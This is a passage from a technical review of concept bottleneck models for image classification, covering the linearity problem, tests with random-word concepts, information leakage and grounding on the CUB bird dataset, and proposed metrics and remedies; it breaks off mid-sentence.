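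Post-hoc CBM (2022) also adds a concept layer to a trained network. It gets its concepts either from labelled example pictures or from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, in which case CLIP turns the words into vectors. LaBo uses GPT-3 to generate phrases and selects a varied subset that helps to tell the classes apart. It uses up to 10,000 phrases for ImageNet, and according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), this makes its decisions difficult to explain.

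*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector that accepts any phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it. If the detector finds "red beak" in a photograph with enough confidence, the photograph gets that label. The method discards phrases that the detector never finds. A concept layer then learns from these labels, much as it would from human ones.

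| Method | Source of concepts | Source of scores | Backbone | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | ConceptNet, or concepts with labelled pictures | CLIP's text vectors, or classifiers trained on the pictures | CLIP for text, any for pictures | Sparse |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | CLIP's image and text vectors | CLIP | Not sparse |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | Projection fitted to CLIP's scores | Any | About 30 concepts per class |
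| VLG-CBM | Language model, filtered by a detector | Classifiers trained on the detector's labels | Any | About 5 concepts per class |

### Accuracy on the same backbone

Oikarinen and colleagues compared their model with ordinary linear layers on the same backbones. The table also includes VLG-CBM results from Srivastava and colleagues, who used the same types of backbone with five concepts per class.

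| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on activations | 88.80% | 70.10% | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| The same, 25–35 weights per class | 82.96% | 58.34% | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled pictures | 70.50% | 43.20% | 59.60% | – | – |
| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP text | 84.50% | 56.00% | – | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
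| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 75.79% | – | 73.15% |

The label-free model loses 2.4 to 5 points compared with the full linear layer. It does better than the sparse linear layer on three of the five datasets, probably because each concept score combines many of the backbone's units, so 30 scores can draw on more of the network than 30 raw activations. VLG-CBM loses less than a point on CIFAR-10 and CUB with only five concepts per class, though a later test with random words revealed another explanation for the CUB result.

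### Two linear layers make one

In March 2026, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, described what they call the linearity problem. The label-free model computes its concept scores as W<sub>c</sub>f(x) and its class scores by applying W<sub>f</sub> to them. The class scores are therefore

W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>f(x) = Wf(x), where W = W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>.

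This has the same form as a linear probe on the backbone. Standardising the concept scores in between doesn't change that, because it only shifts and rescales them.

With enough concepts, the reverse also holds, and the model can copy any linear probe exactly. Suppose the backbone has d features and the k rows of W<sub>c</sub> include d independent directions, which requires k to be at least d. Then the matrix W<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>c</sub> has an inverse. For a probe with any weights V, choose

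W<sub>f</sub> = V(W<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>c</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>.

Multiplying by W<sub>c</sub> gives W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub> = V. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the concepts are called.

For example, suppose a backbone has two features, and the concept model uses two concepts, "emperors" with direction (1, 1) and "magistrate" with direction (1, −1). A probe that recognises goldfish has the weights (3, 1). If the concept model gives "emperors" a weight of 2 and "magistrate" a weight of 1, it will recognise goldfish exactly as well as the probe, because 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1).

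The directions can even be random. Srivastava and colleagues had already proved that, with k random directions, the average squared error in copying a probe's score is at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where w is the probe's weight vector and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when k equals d.

With fewer than d concepts, the model can't copy every probe, because its class weights must be combinations of the available concept directions. If "emperors" were the only concept in the example, every class's weights would be multiples of (1, 1), so no class could have the weights (3, 1). The label-free model for CUB has this limit, with 211 concepts for 512 features. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, but its sparse final layer limits each class to about 30 directions.

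The scores can still be right despite the collapse into one linear map, because a good wheel detector can be a linear function of the backbone's features. However, a model with meaningless detectors can be as accurate as one with good detectors.

### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used one list of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm", and another of words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. A vision-language model can score a photograph against "gsankm" as easily as against "striped". Linear concept models trained on either list exceeded 85% accuracy. A linear concept model using suitable phrases from GPT-3 reached 87.96%, while a linear probe reached 91.30%. The top five concepts in the explanation for one image were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

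The 2,500 strings outnumber the backbone's 2,048 features, so high accuracy is expected on algebraic grounds. But random phrases can also work well when there are far fewer of them than features. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used a version of CLIP with 512 features and built concepts from one to five random dictionary words. On CIFAR-10, a model with 64 of these phrases reached 90% accuracy, perhaps because ten very different classes can be separated using few directions.

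Each method then used the same number of concepts on a given dataset, from 60 for CIFAR-10 to 400 for CUB and Tiny ImageNet, with no sparsity penalty.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Human actions | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94.59% | 77.53% | 95.00% | 71.68% | 75.25% |
| Post-hoc CBM with ConceptNet | 91.15% | 68.98% | – | – | 71.07% |
| LaBo | 90.93% | 70.98% | 84.62% | 65.13% | 69.86% |
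| Random phrases | 89.20% | 68.50% | 79.15% | 52.23% | 68.78% |

LaBo's phrases give accuracy only 1.1 points higher than random phrases on Tiny ImageNet, but 12.9 points higher on birds. The choice of phrases can therefore matter a great deal when the classes are hard to tell apart and the concepts don't outnumber the features. Even on birds, a classifier using random phrases identifies the correct species, out of 200, in more than half of the photographs.

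### A nonlinear step and help from a probe

Tapli and colleagues tried to make accuracy depend on the concept names by replacing W<sub>c</sub> with two linear layers and a step between them that sets negative values to zero, so the class scores no longer reduce to a single linear map. With this change, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, and results varied much more from run to run.

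The nonlinear step also lowers accuracy when the concepts are suitable. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the researchers used distillation. They trained the concept model to predict the correct labels and to match the score that a linear probe on the same backbone gives each class.

| Concept encoder | Correct labels only | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Nonlinear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

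Distillation closes about a third of the nonlinear model's 9-point accuracy gap with the probe. On the scene dataset Places365, it raises accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still far below the probe's 47.33%. Using scores from the vision-language model SigLIP instead of those from SAIL, another such model, raises the distilled model's accuracy on ImageNet100 to 90.12%. With a stronger backbone, it reaches 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for that backbone's probe.

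These numbers don't prove that the stronger models rely on what their concepts mean. The distilled nonlinear model reaches about 85% accuracy with suitable concepts, and after the 25-point drop it still reaches about 60% with meaningless ones, where guessing would give 1%. The nonlinear encoder also learns to reproduce the vision-language model's scores, each of which is a linear function of that model's image vector. With enough phrases, a perfect encoder would therefore let the final layer act as a linear probe on the vision-language model, whatever the phrases were. Distillation adds another risk because it trains the concept model to imitate a teacher that has no concepts. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

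### Scoring a list before training

A developer could also reject an unsuitable list before training anything. Tapli and colleagues propose taking the 100 highest-scoring phrases for an image, converting their scores into probabilities p that add to 1, and computing the entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is low if a few phrases stand out, and rises to log 100, or 4.61, if all 100 fit equally well.

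With the vision-language model SAIL on ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.50 for the Roman law words and 4.57 for the random strings. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to an even spread over about 39 phrases, and 4.50 to an even spread over about 90.

The score works much less well with CLIP, which most of these methods use. On ImageNet100, the suitable phrases and the Roman law words scored almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480 (lower is better). On CUB, the Roman law words scored better than the human-written bird attributes, at 4.422 against 4.456, and the order was also wrong on Places365. CLIP gives different phrases similar scores, so the entropy varies little between lists. A developer would have to test the score on known good and bad lists for each vision-language model before relying on it.

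### Limiting the number of concepts

The algebra suggests another remedy, which is to let each class use very few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

NEC = (1/C) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[(W<sub>f</sub>)<sub>ij</sub> ≠ 0],

where C is the number of classes and the bracket counts 1 for each nonzero weight. They compared methods at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to read. All the models in this table use the same CLIP backbone, and the "untrained" layer has random weights.

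| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.55% | 29.52% | 25.37% | 18.04% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 60.38% | 59.74% |

Accuracy with a limit on concepts per class distinguishes trained layers from random ones much better than unrestricted accuracy does, but it can still fail when the backbone has already learned the task. With a ResNet-18 trained on the 200 bird species, an untrained layer reached 68.91% at five concepts per class, well above the label-free model's 53.51%. That network's features probably separate the species so well that a few random mixtures of the features are enough to classify the birds.

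A chart of a model's five most important concepts can leave out others that often decide the answer, unless the model was trained to use only five per class. Srivastava and colleagues took finished models for CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 81% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's decisions, because that model had been trained with the limit.

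### Labels that give away the class

Another weakness of VLG-CBM is that it can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced all its bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and retrained the model. It came close to its backbone's accuracy of 76.67% while using only one or two phrases per prediction.

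This happens because the detector, to save time, labels each photograph by searching only for the phrases that the language model wrote for that photograph's species. If "bird pizza" is listed only for the great grey shrike, every photograph with that label shows a great grey shrike. A unit that learns to predict "bird pizza" therefore learns to detect that species. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because one such unit is enough to recognise the species.

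De Santis and colleagues counted concepts with a variant of NEC called the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight, and the NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is 3. Unlike NEC, NCC lets a class have many possible concepts, as long as each decision depends on few of them. A model can then use different concepts to recognize pineapples in a field and peeled pineapples.

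When the researchers had the detector search every photograph for every phrase, VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds at an NCC of 5 was 69.12%. Srivastava and colleagues had reported 75.79% under the slightly stricter NEC limit, so at least part of that figure seems to have come from the labelling shortcut. Removing the shortcut for ImageNet would take about 300 days of computing on one graphics processor.

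Real phrases then did only slightly better than random ones when the model used few concepts. De Santis and colleagues also built a model that takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. At an NCC of 5, it reached 73.70% accuracy and clearly outperformed its random-word version, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more contributing concepts. Models using random words were still far more accurate than guessing, so the researchers concluded that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

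### Are the phrases any good?

Some generated phrases describe things that no photograph can show. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" among the label-free model's concepts, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in lists for photographs of skin lesions. Training can still fit a projection to CLIP's scores for such a phrase, and the projection may well help to classify images, but it can't detect loudness or warmth. According to Gong and colleagues, many concepts are poor because language models usually write them without reference to the training images or to what the image encoder can distinguish.

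CLIP may score a concept wrongly even when the phrase naming it is sensible. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compared CLIP's scores with human concept labels. On CUB, a model built on those scores chose the right species 75.84% of the time, but its concept accuracy was only 24.43%. On a dataset of 18 easier concepts, classification accuracy was 95.63% and concept accuracy was 58.85%. CUB's human labels are noisy, which lowers the concept accuracy somewhat, but the gap is so large that most of the species information must reach the classifier through something other than correct concepts.

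The detector-based method doesn't fully solve this. De Santis and colleagues measured how often VLG-CBM's concept layer scored a photograph with a concept higher than one without it. When the detector searched every photograph for every phrase, the average on birds was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector also supplied the labels for this test, so the figure could be low because some phrases can't be learned from the images, because the detector often mislabels the images, or both.

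It isn't clear that concept lists written by a language model are better than those drawn from a general vocabulary. In Wang and Paschke's comparison, ConceptNet's concepts gave slightly higher accuracy than LaBo's on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and 2 points lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. These differences are small, and random phrases came close on all three datasets. But Oikarinen and colleagues' method was more accurate with GPT-3's phrases than with ConceptNet's. Neither result shows which list describes the images more truthfully.

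### Fewer concepts without losing accuracy

Wang and Paschke arranged the classes in a tree to stop a model from combining unrelated concepts. Their concept flow model groups classes whose average CLIP vectors are close together. At each branching point, a small linear layer chooses a branch using only that point's concepts. For a photograph of a cat, the model might give "animal" rather than "vehicle" a probability of 0.9, "domesticated" 0.8 and "cat" 0.7. It multiplies these to get about 0.50, then rescales the result using a learned adjustment for each class. An ordinary bottleneck model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" when it classified a cat, but the tree kept those concepts on the vehicle branch.

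| | CIFAR-10 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo: accuracy | 90.93% | 65.13% | 69.86% |
| LaBo: concepts per class | 58 | 358 | 369 |
| Tree: accuracy | 91.59% | 65.68% | 70.79% |
| Tree: concepts per class | 7 | 109 | 92 |
| Tree with random phrases: accuracy | 76.46% | 47.08% | 64.89% |

The tree matches LaBo's accuracy with far fewer concepts per class and benefits less from random phrases. Each branching point needs enough directions of its own, so a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random phrases as a flat model. When the researchers gave every branching point as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the two models were almost equally accurate. The tree makes the linearity problem harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. A person would also struggle to check 109 concepts for each bird, and some are wrong, such as "orange streaks" for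 a kingfisher that had none.

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) went further by choosing concepts for each task one at a time. It takes them from a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't need a language model to propose them. A small neural network trained on the same backbone serves as the teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher and looks for concepts in the parts of those images that only the teacher uses. It adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining difference, then retrains the final layer. As a control, the researchers also added concepts at random.

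| Task | Chosen concepts | Gap to teacher | Random concepts | Gap to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On most tasks, a model using 34 to 166 chosen concepts is about as accurate as the teacher. A model using randomly selected concepts is also about as accurate, except on skin lesions, but it needs more of them. For ordinary photographs, careful selection therefore mainly makes the model smaller. The images that most activate a chosen concept also resemble one another more, which should make the concept easier to name.

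The final layer learns to work with any number of concepts, added in the order the method chose them, so it can stop once its confidence is high enough. Two concepts were enough to recognise one gorilla with more than 90% confidence, while a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%.

Stammer and colleagues warn that their method selects concepts for agreeing with the teacher model, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the concept model will probably do so too, but a person has a realistic chance of noticing this when there are only a few dozen concepts. Naming each concept with an automated agent, which generates or edits images to test what activates it, is also affordable for a few dozen concepts but would cost too much for thousands. The researchers recommend that people check these names before anyone uses such a model for important decisions,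 but their own experiments did not include this check.

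## Whether the accuracy comes from the named concepts

A concept model can be accurate even when its concepts are random words, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. High concept accuracy doesn't show this either. A concept score can be correct but also carry other information about the class, which is called leakage. It can also be correct for the wrong reason, which is a lack of grounding. These two failures need different tests and remedies.

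### Leakage and grounding

Suppose two bird species both have white bellies, and a model scores "white belly" at 0.71 for every bird of the first species and 0.74 for every bird of the second. Any score above 0.5 counts as "present", so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But a final layer that computes 1,000 × score − 725 gets −15 for the first species and +15 for the second, so it separates them perfectly even though both have white bellies.

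This is *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* gives a formal definition. The score Ĉ<sub>i</sub> of concept i leaks information about the label Y when

I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; Y) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; Y),

where C<sub>i</sub> is the true concept and I is mutual information. If the two species are equally common, the true concept provides 0 bits of information about which one is in the picture, and the score provides 1 bit, which is all there is. A score can also leak information about other concepts, and information can bypass the scores through unnamed units.

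A score is *grounded* if it depends on the image evidence a person would use for the concept. A "curved beak" score that depends on the bird's tail is not grounded, even if it is always right. Leakage and poor grounding can occur separately. If one species has a slightly brighter white belly, the belly scores above might depend only on the belly and still leak. The "curved beak" score would leak nothing if it were always exactly 0 or 1 and matched the true concept, but it would still be ungrounded. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop the belly scores from leaking, but the beak score would still depend on the tail.

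Either failure can make a correction go wrong. If someone looks at the beak and changes the beak score, they change a number that the final layer uses as evidence about the tail.

### Early findings

Researchers found signs of both problems soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the score evidently contained much more information than the concept itself. Models trained independently or sequentially, whose concept scores are not adjusted to help predict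 the label, generally had errors close to those for the true concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a concept's score. On bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so preventing leakage did not tie the concepts to the matching parts of the image. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

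One remedy for leakage is to round the concept scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. A model with unrounded scores was still highly accurate, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that natural remedies don't fully work, and they suspected that leakage could persist whatever form the scores take. Concept whitening, for example, makes a layer's axes uncorrelated, but a single axis can still encode several concepts.

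In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez reported that training the final layer on predicted probabilities instead of true concepts makes the label predictions more accurate, but corrupts the concept predictions and makes corrections less useful. They named an insufficient set of concepts as one of two causes of leakage. Their models round the concept scores, and one version also accounts for how concepts depend on one another.

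### What the bird labels can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) tested for both failures on the field's standard benchmark, starting with its labels. The usual labels are set by majority vote for each species, so they effectively encode the species. A model can therefore score 100% on concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its concepts, without detecting any of them in the image. The looked-up values are all exactly 0 or 1, so rounding wouldn't change them.

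The species-level labels agree with the workers' original labels for individual photographs on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raises the agreement to about 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, a worker saw a concept that the species-level label marks as absent. In the rest, the species-level label includes a concept that the worker did not mark.

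Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a detector that follows the evidence in each photograph would agree with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, so the 95% that bottleneck models typically reach must come partly from recognising the species. They seem right that the models partly recognise the species, but 82% is probably too low, because some disagreements between the workers' labels and the species-level labels are workers' mistakes, which a good detector would not repeat. Bottleneck models trained on the workers' labels matched the species-level labels 84% of the time and the workers' labels only 80% of the time, perhaps because voting removes some of the errors.

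Saralajew and colleagues next trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels for each photograph, without the images. The best one, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Concept models that start from the photograph have reported accuracies above 70%. That gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation, even though the researchers treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling. They do so because the labels are noisy and an image model can also use graded evidence that a yes-or-no label discards.

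### Rebuilding a model's answers from its scores

If a model's decisions pass through its concept scores, a linear probe trained on those scores should match the model's accuracy. The table compares a jointly trained bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which gives its final layer a vector for each concept. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores |
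|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embeddings, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for each photograph, accuracy falls 15 points when a probe can use only the concept embedding model's scores. A probe on the model's internal vectors recovers the full accuracy, at 68.6%, so the vectors contain information that a person looking at the scores can't see. The bottleneck model's gaps are smaller and harder to interpret because its final layer was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not.

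The last column separates two forms of leakage. With labels for each photograph, rounding lowers the concept embedding model's accuracy by another 13 points, which means that much of the species information was in fine differences, like that between 0.71 and 0.74. With species-level labels, rounding barely changes accuracy because the pattern of yes and no answers is already enough to identify the species.

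### How much of the bird a detector can see

Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the design choices that let species information into the scores. They built a model in which each concept has its own learned vector, p<sub>i</sub>. At every position (u, v) in the image, the network computes a separate feature vector for that concept, z<sub>i</sub>(u, v), and the concept's score is its best match anywhere:

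s<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>u,v</sub> cos(z<sub>i</sub>(u, v), p<sub>i</sub>).

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. An ordinary concept score also depends on their lengths, so an image with a long feature vector can raise many scores at once. In a standard bottleneck model, fixing all lengths at 1 reduced concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The model had evidently relied on the lengths to tell species apart.

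The experiment used BagNets, convolutional networks whose features each cover only a small square of the 224-pixel-wide image, to control how much of the bird each feature can depend on. The table gives results with species-level labels. A probe on the frozen scores measures how much species information those scores contain.

| Backbone | Visible patch | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
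|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Reducing the visible patch to 33 pixels lowers species accuracy by 29 points, to near the 37.5% reference. Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from features that no single small patch contains. Reducing the patch further, to 17 and 9 pixels, gives weaker evidence because the detectors themselves get much worse. A 9-pixel patch is often too small to show the shape of a beak or the pattern on a wing.

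The two BagNet-33 rows make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in training. Training the scores to also predict the species raises the probe's accuracy by 12 points but lowers concept accuracy by 20, so better concept detection can't explain the gain.

The researchers did not test every combination of design choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the patch size. They therefore regard the results as evidence of where species information gets in, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

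### The head stands in for the wing and the tail

A BagNet score comes from one known patch, so grounding can be checked directly. CUB gives the location of parts such as the beak, wing and tail in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often a concept's strongest patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part, using only photographs where the concept was present and the model had detected it.

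| Part the concept describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model detects body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. This satisfies the training objective because all images of a species share the same labels and the head is very distinctive, so a patch that identifies the species by its head also predicts every other concept. Labels for each photograph weaken this shortcut, because a wing may be visible in one picture and hidden in the next, but they don't remove it. Tails and legs are small enough that the model rarely finds them with either kind of label.

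Limiting a detector to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right patch. Whether it does depends on the labels as well as the design of the network.

### Blurring the evidence

The location test works only for models with local features, so the audit also includes a second test that works for any model. The researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell, then did the same with a random area. If the score is grounded in the right part, it should fall much more when that part is blurred. Both models in this test were trained on species-level labels.

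Blurring the correct part of the bird lowered the local model's average score by 0.437, while blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08. For the concept embedding model, the drops were 0.034 and about 0.017. The two models' scores can't be compared directly, because the local model's run from −1 to 1 and the concept embedding model's run from 0 to 1. But blurring the correct part had about five times the effect of blurring a random area on the local model, and about twice the effect on the concept embedding model. Blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered the concept embedding model's scores by 0.031, almost as much as blurring the correct part.

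Yet blurring the relevant part changed the concept embedding model's choice of species in 19.4% of cases. Its decision depended on that part, but a person watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

The local model's average also hides the problem with heads. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their matching concepts by only 0.135.

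Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores meet a condition that corrections depend on, but did not test corrections. All their results come from one dataset with unusually poor labels. However, the audit cites similar tests on label-free models, whose scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after researchers deleted the region a concept describes.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

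Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage results from how people train bottleneck models. The concept loss requires each component of the layer to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing stops it from containing more. A component could even encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the excess. Training maximises

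log q(y | z) + β Σ<sub>j</sub> log q(c<sub>j</sub> | z<sub>j</sub>) − γ Σ<sub>j</sub> KL(p(z<sub>j</sub> | x) ‖ q(z<sub>j</sub> | c<sub>j</sub>)).

The first term rewards predicting the label y from the components z, and the second rewards predicting each concept c<sub>j</sub> from its own component z<sub>j</sub>. The third term, which is new, penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the distribution of z<sub>j</sub> given the image x and its distribution given only the concept. If the two distributions are the same, the image adds no information about z<sub>j</sub> beyond what the concept provides. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty.

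The penalty is simple to compute for a yes-or-no concept. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The one based on the concept is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The network centres the other on a value m, so the penalty when the concept is present is (m − 3)²/2. Suppose "white belly" has m = 2.5 for one species and 3.5 for another. The penalty is 0.125 for each, and moving both to 3 removes the penalty and the difference between the species. The random spread around m also hides differences as small as the one between 0.71 and 0.74. A person can correct a concept by setting its component to 3 or −3, without the percentiles that Koh and colleagues had to use.

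To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant attributes off the concept list. They then estimated what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the components removed, beyond what the true concepts did. In the "robot arm" images, the task is to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts barely help.

| Model | Robot arm: leakage | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | Accuracy | Birds: leakage | Accuracy |
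|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robot arm images, the penalty eliminates leakage, along with the three quarters of the accuracy that had never come from the concepts. It has much less effect on photographs. The strong penalty lowers accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on birds, but leakage on CIFAR-10 hardly changes, and the reduction in leakage on birds is about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy on birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%, and corrections worked best with a weak or medium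 penalty.

The penalty also can't improve grounding. It is zero for a "wing" component that depends on the bird's head, as long as the component's value is centred on 3 when the label is "present" and on −3 otherwise.

### Counting the correct concepts

Some datasets have concept labels for each image, which allow a simpler check of whether the concepts a model uses are present. Concept accuracy is a poor measure of this. One blackbird photograph in CUB has 28 of the 312 original attributes, so a model that detected no attributes in it would still have a concept accuracy of 91% on that image.

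Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, use precision instead, which is the share of a model's active concepts that people marked as present in that image. They combine precision (P) with task accuracy (A) and sparsity (S), the share of concepts that are inactive, by taking the harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP).

A harmonic mean is low whenever any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The table shows models for CUB. The first four use the same version of CLIP and either score the attributes with CLIP's text vectors or train detectors for them on the human labels. "Loose" and "strict" are this report's names for ℓ<sub>0</sub> and Bernoulli, two of the methods for choosing which concepts are active in an image.

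| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores, loose | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP scores, strict | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Trained detectors, loose | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Trained detectors, strict | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 0.962 | 0.169 | 0.35 |

The most accurate model has about 51 active concepts per photograph, of which only about eight are correct. The model with the highest Clarity has about 11, of which about six are correct, but it is 5.7 points less accurate. CLIP's scores for these attributes are barely better than guessing, since a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it only about 57% of the time.

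The precision figures are probably somewhat too low because they depend on the same noisy labels as the audit. Panousis and Marcos also note that label-free models were designed for much larger lists of concepts. Precision doesn't measure grounding, since a "yellow wing" prediction that the model infers from the head counts as correct if the wing is yellow.

They also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images, with each concept's contribution to the decision, and asked how likely the model was to be right. A model's average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision, but the difference between these correlations means little with so few models. More worryingly, the correlation with accuracy was −0.47, though not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that people trust explanations whose concepts are correct, but not that this helps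 them recognise when a model is wrong.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who had led the work on concept embeddings, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (June 2026) that it is a mistake to treat leakage as a defect, as all the remedies so far do. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only what the concepts express will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. It will also explain only part of the task, so a leaky model that uses the same concepts and is more often right seems preferable.

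He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation of each concept must split into a part that a correction changes and a remainder, R. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders to contain everything about the label that the image reveals and the concepts don't:

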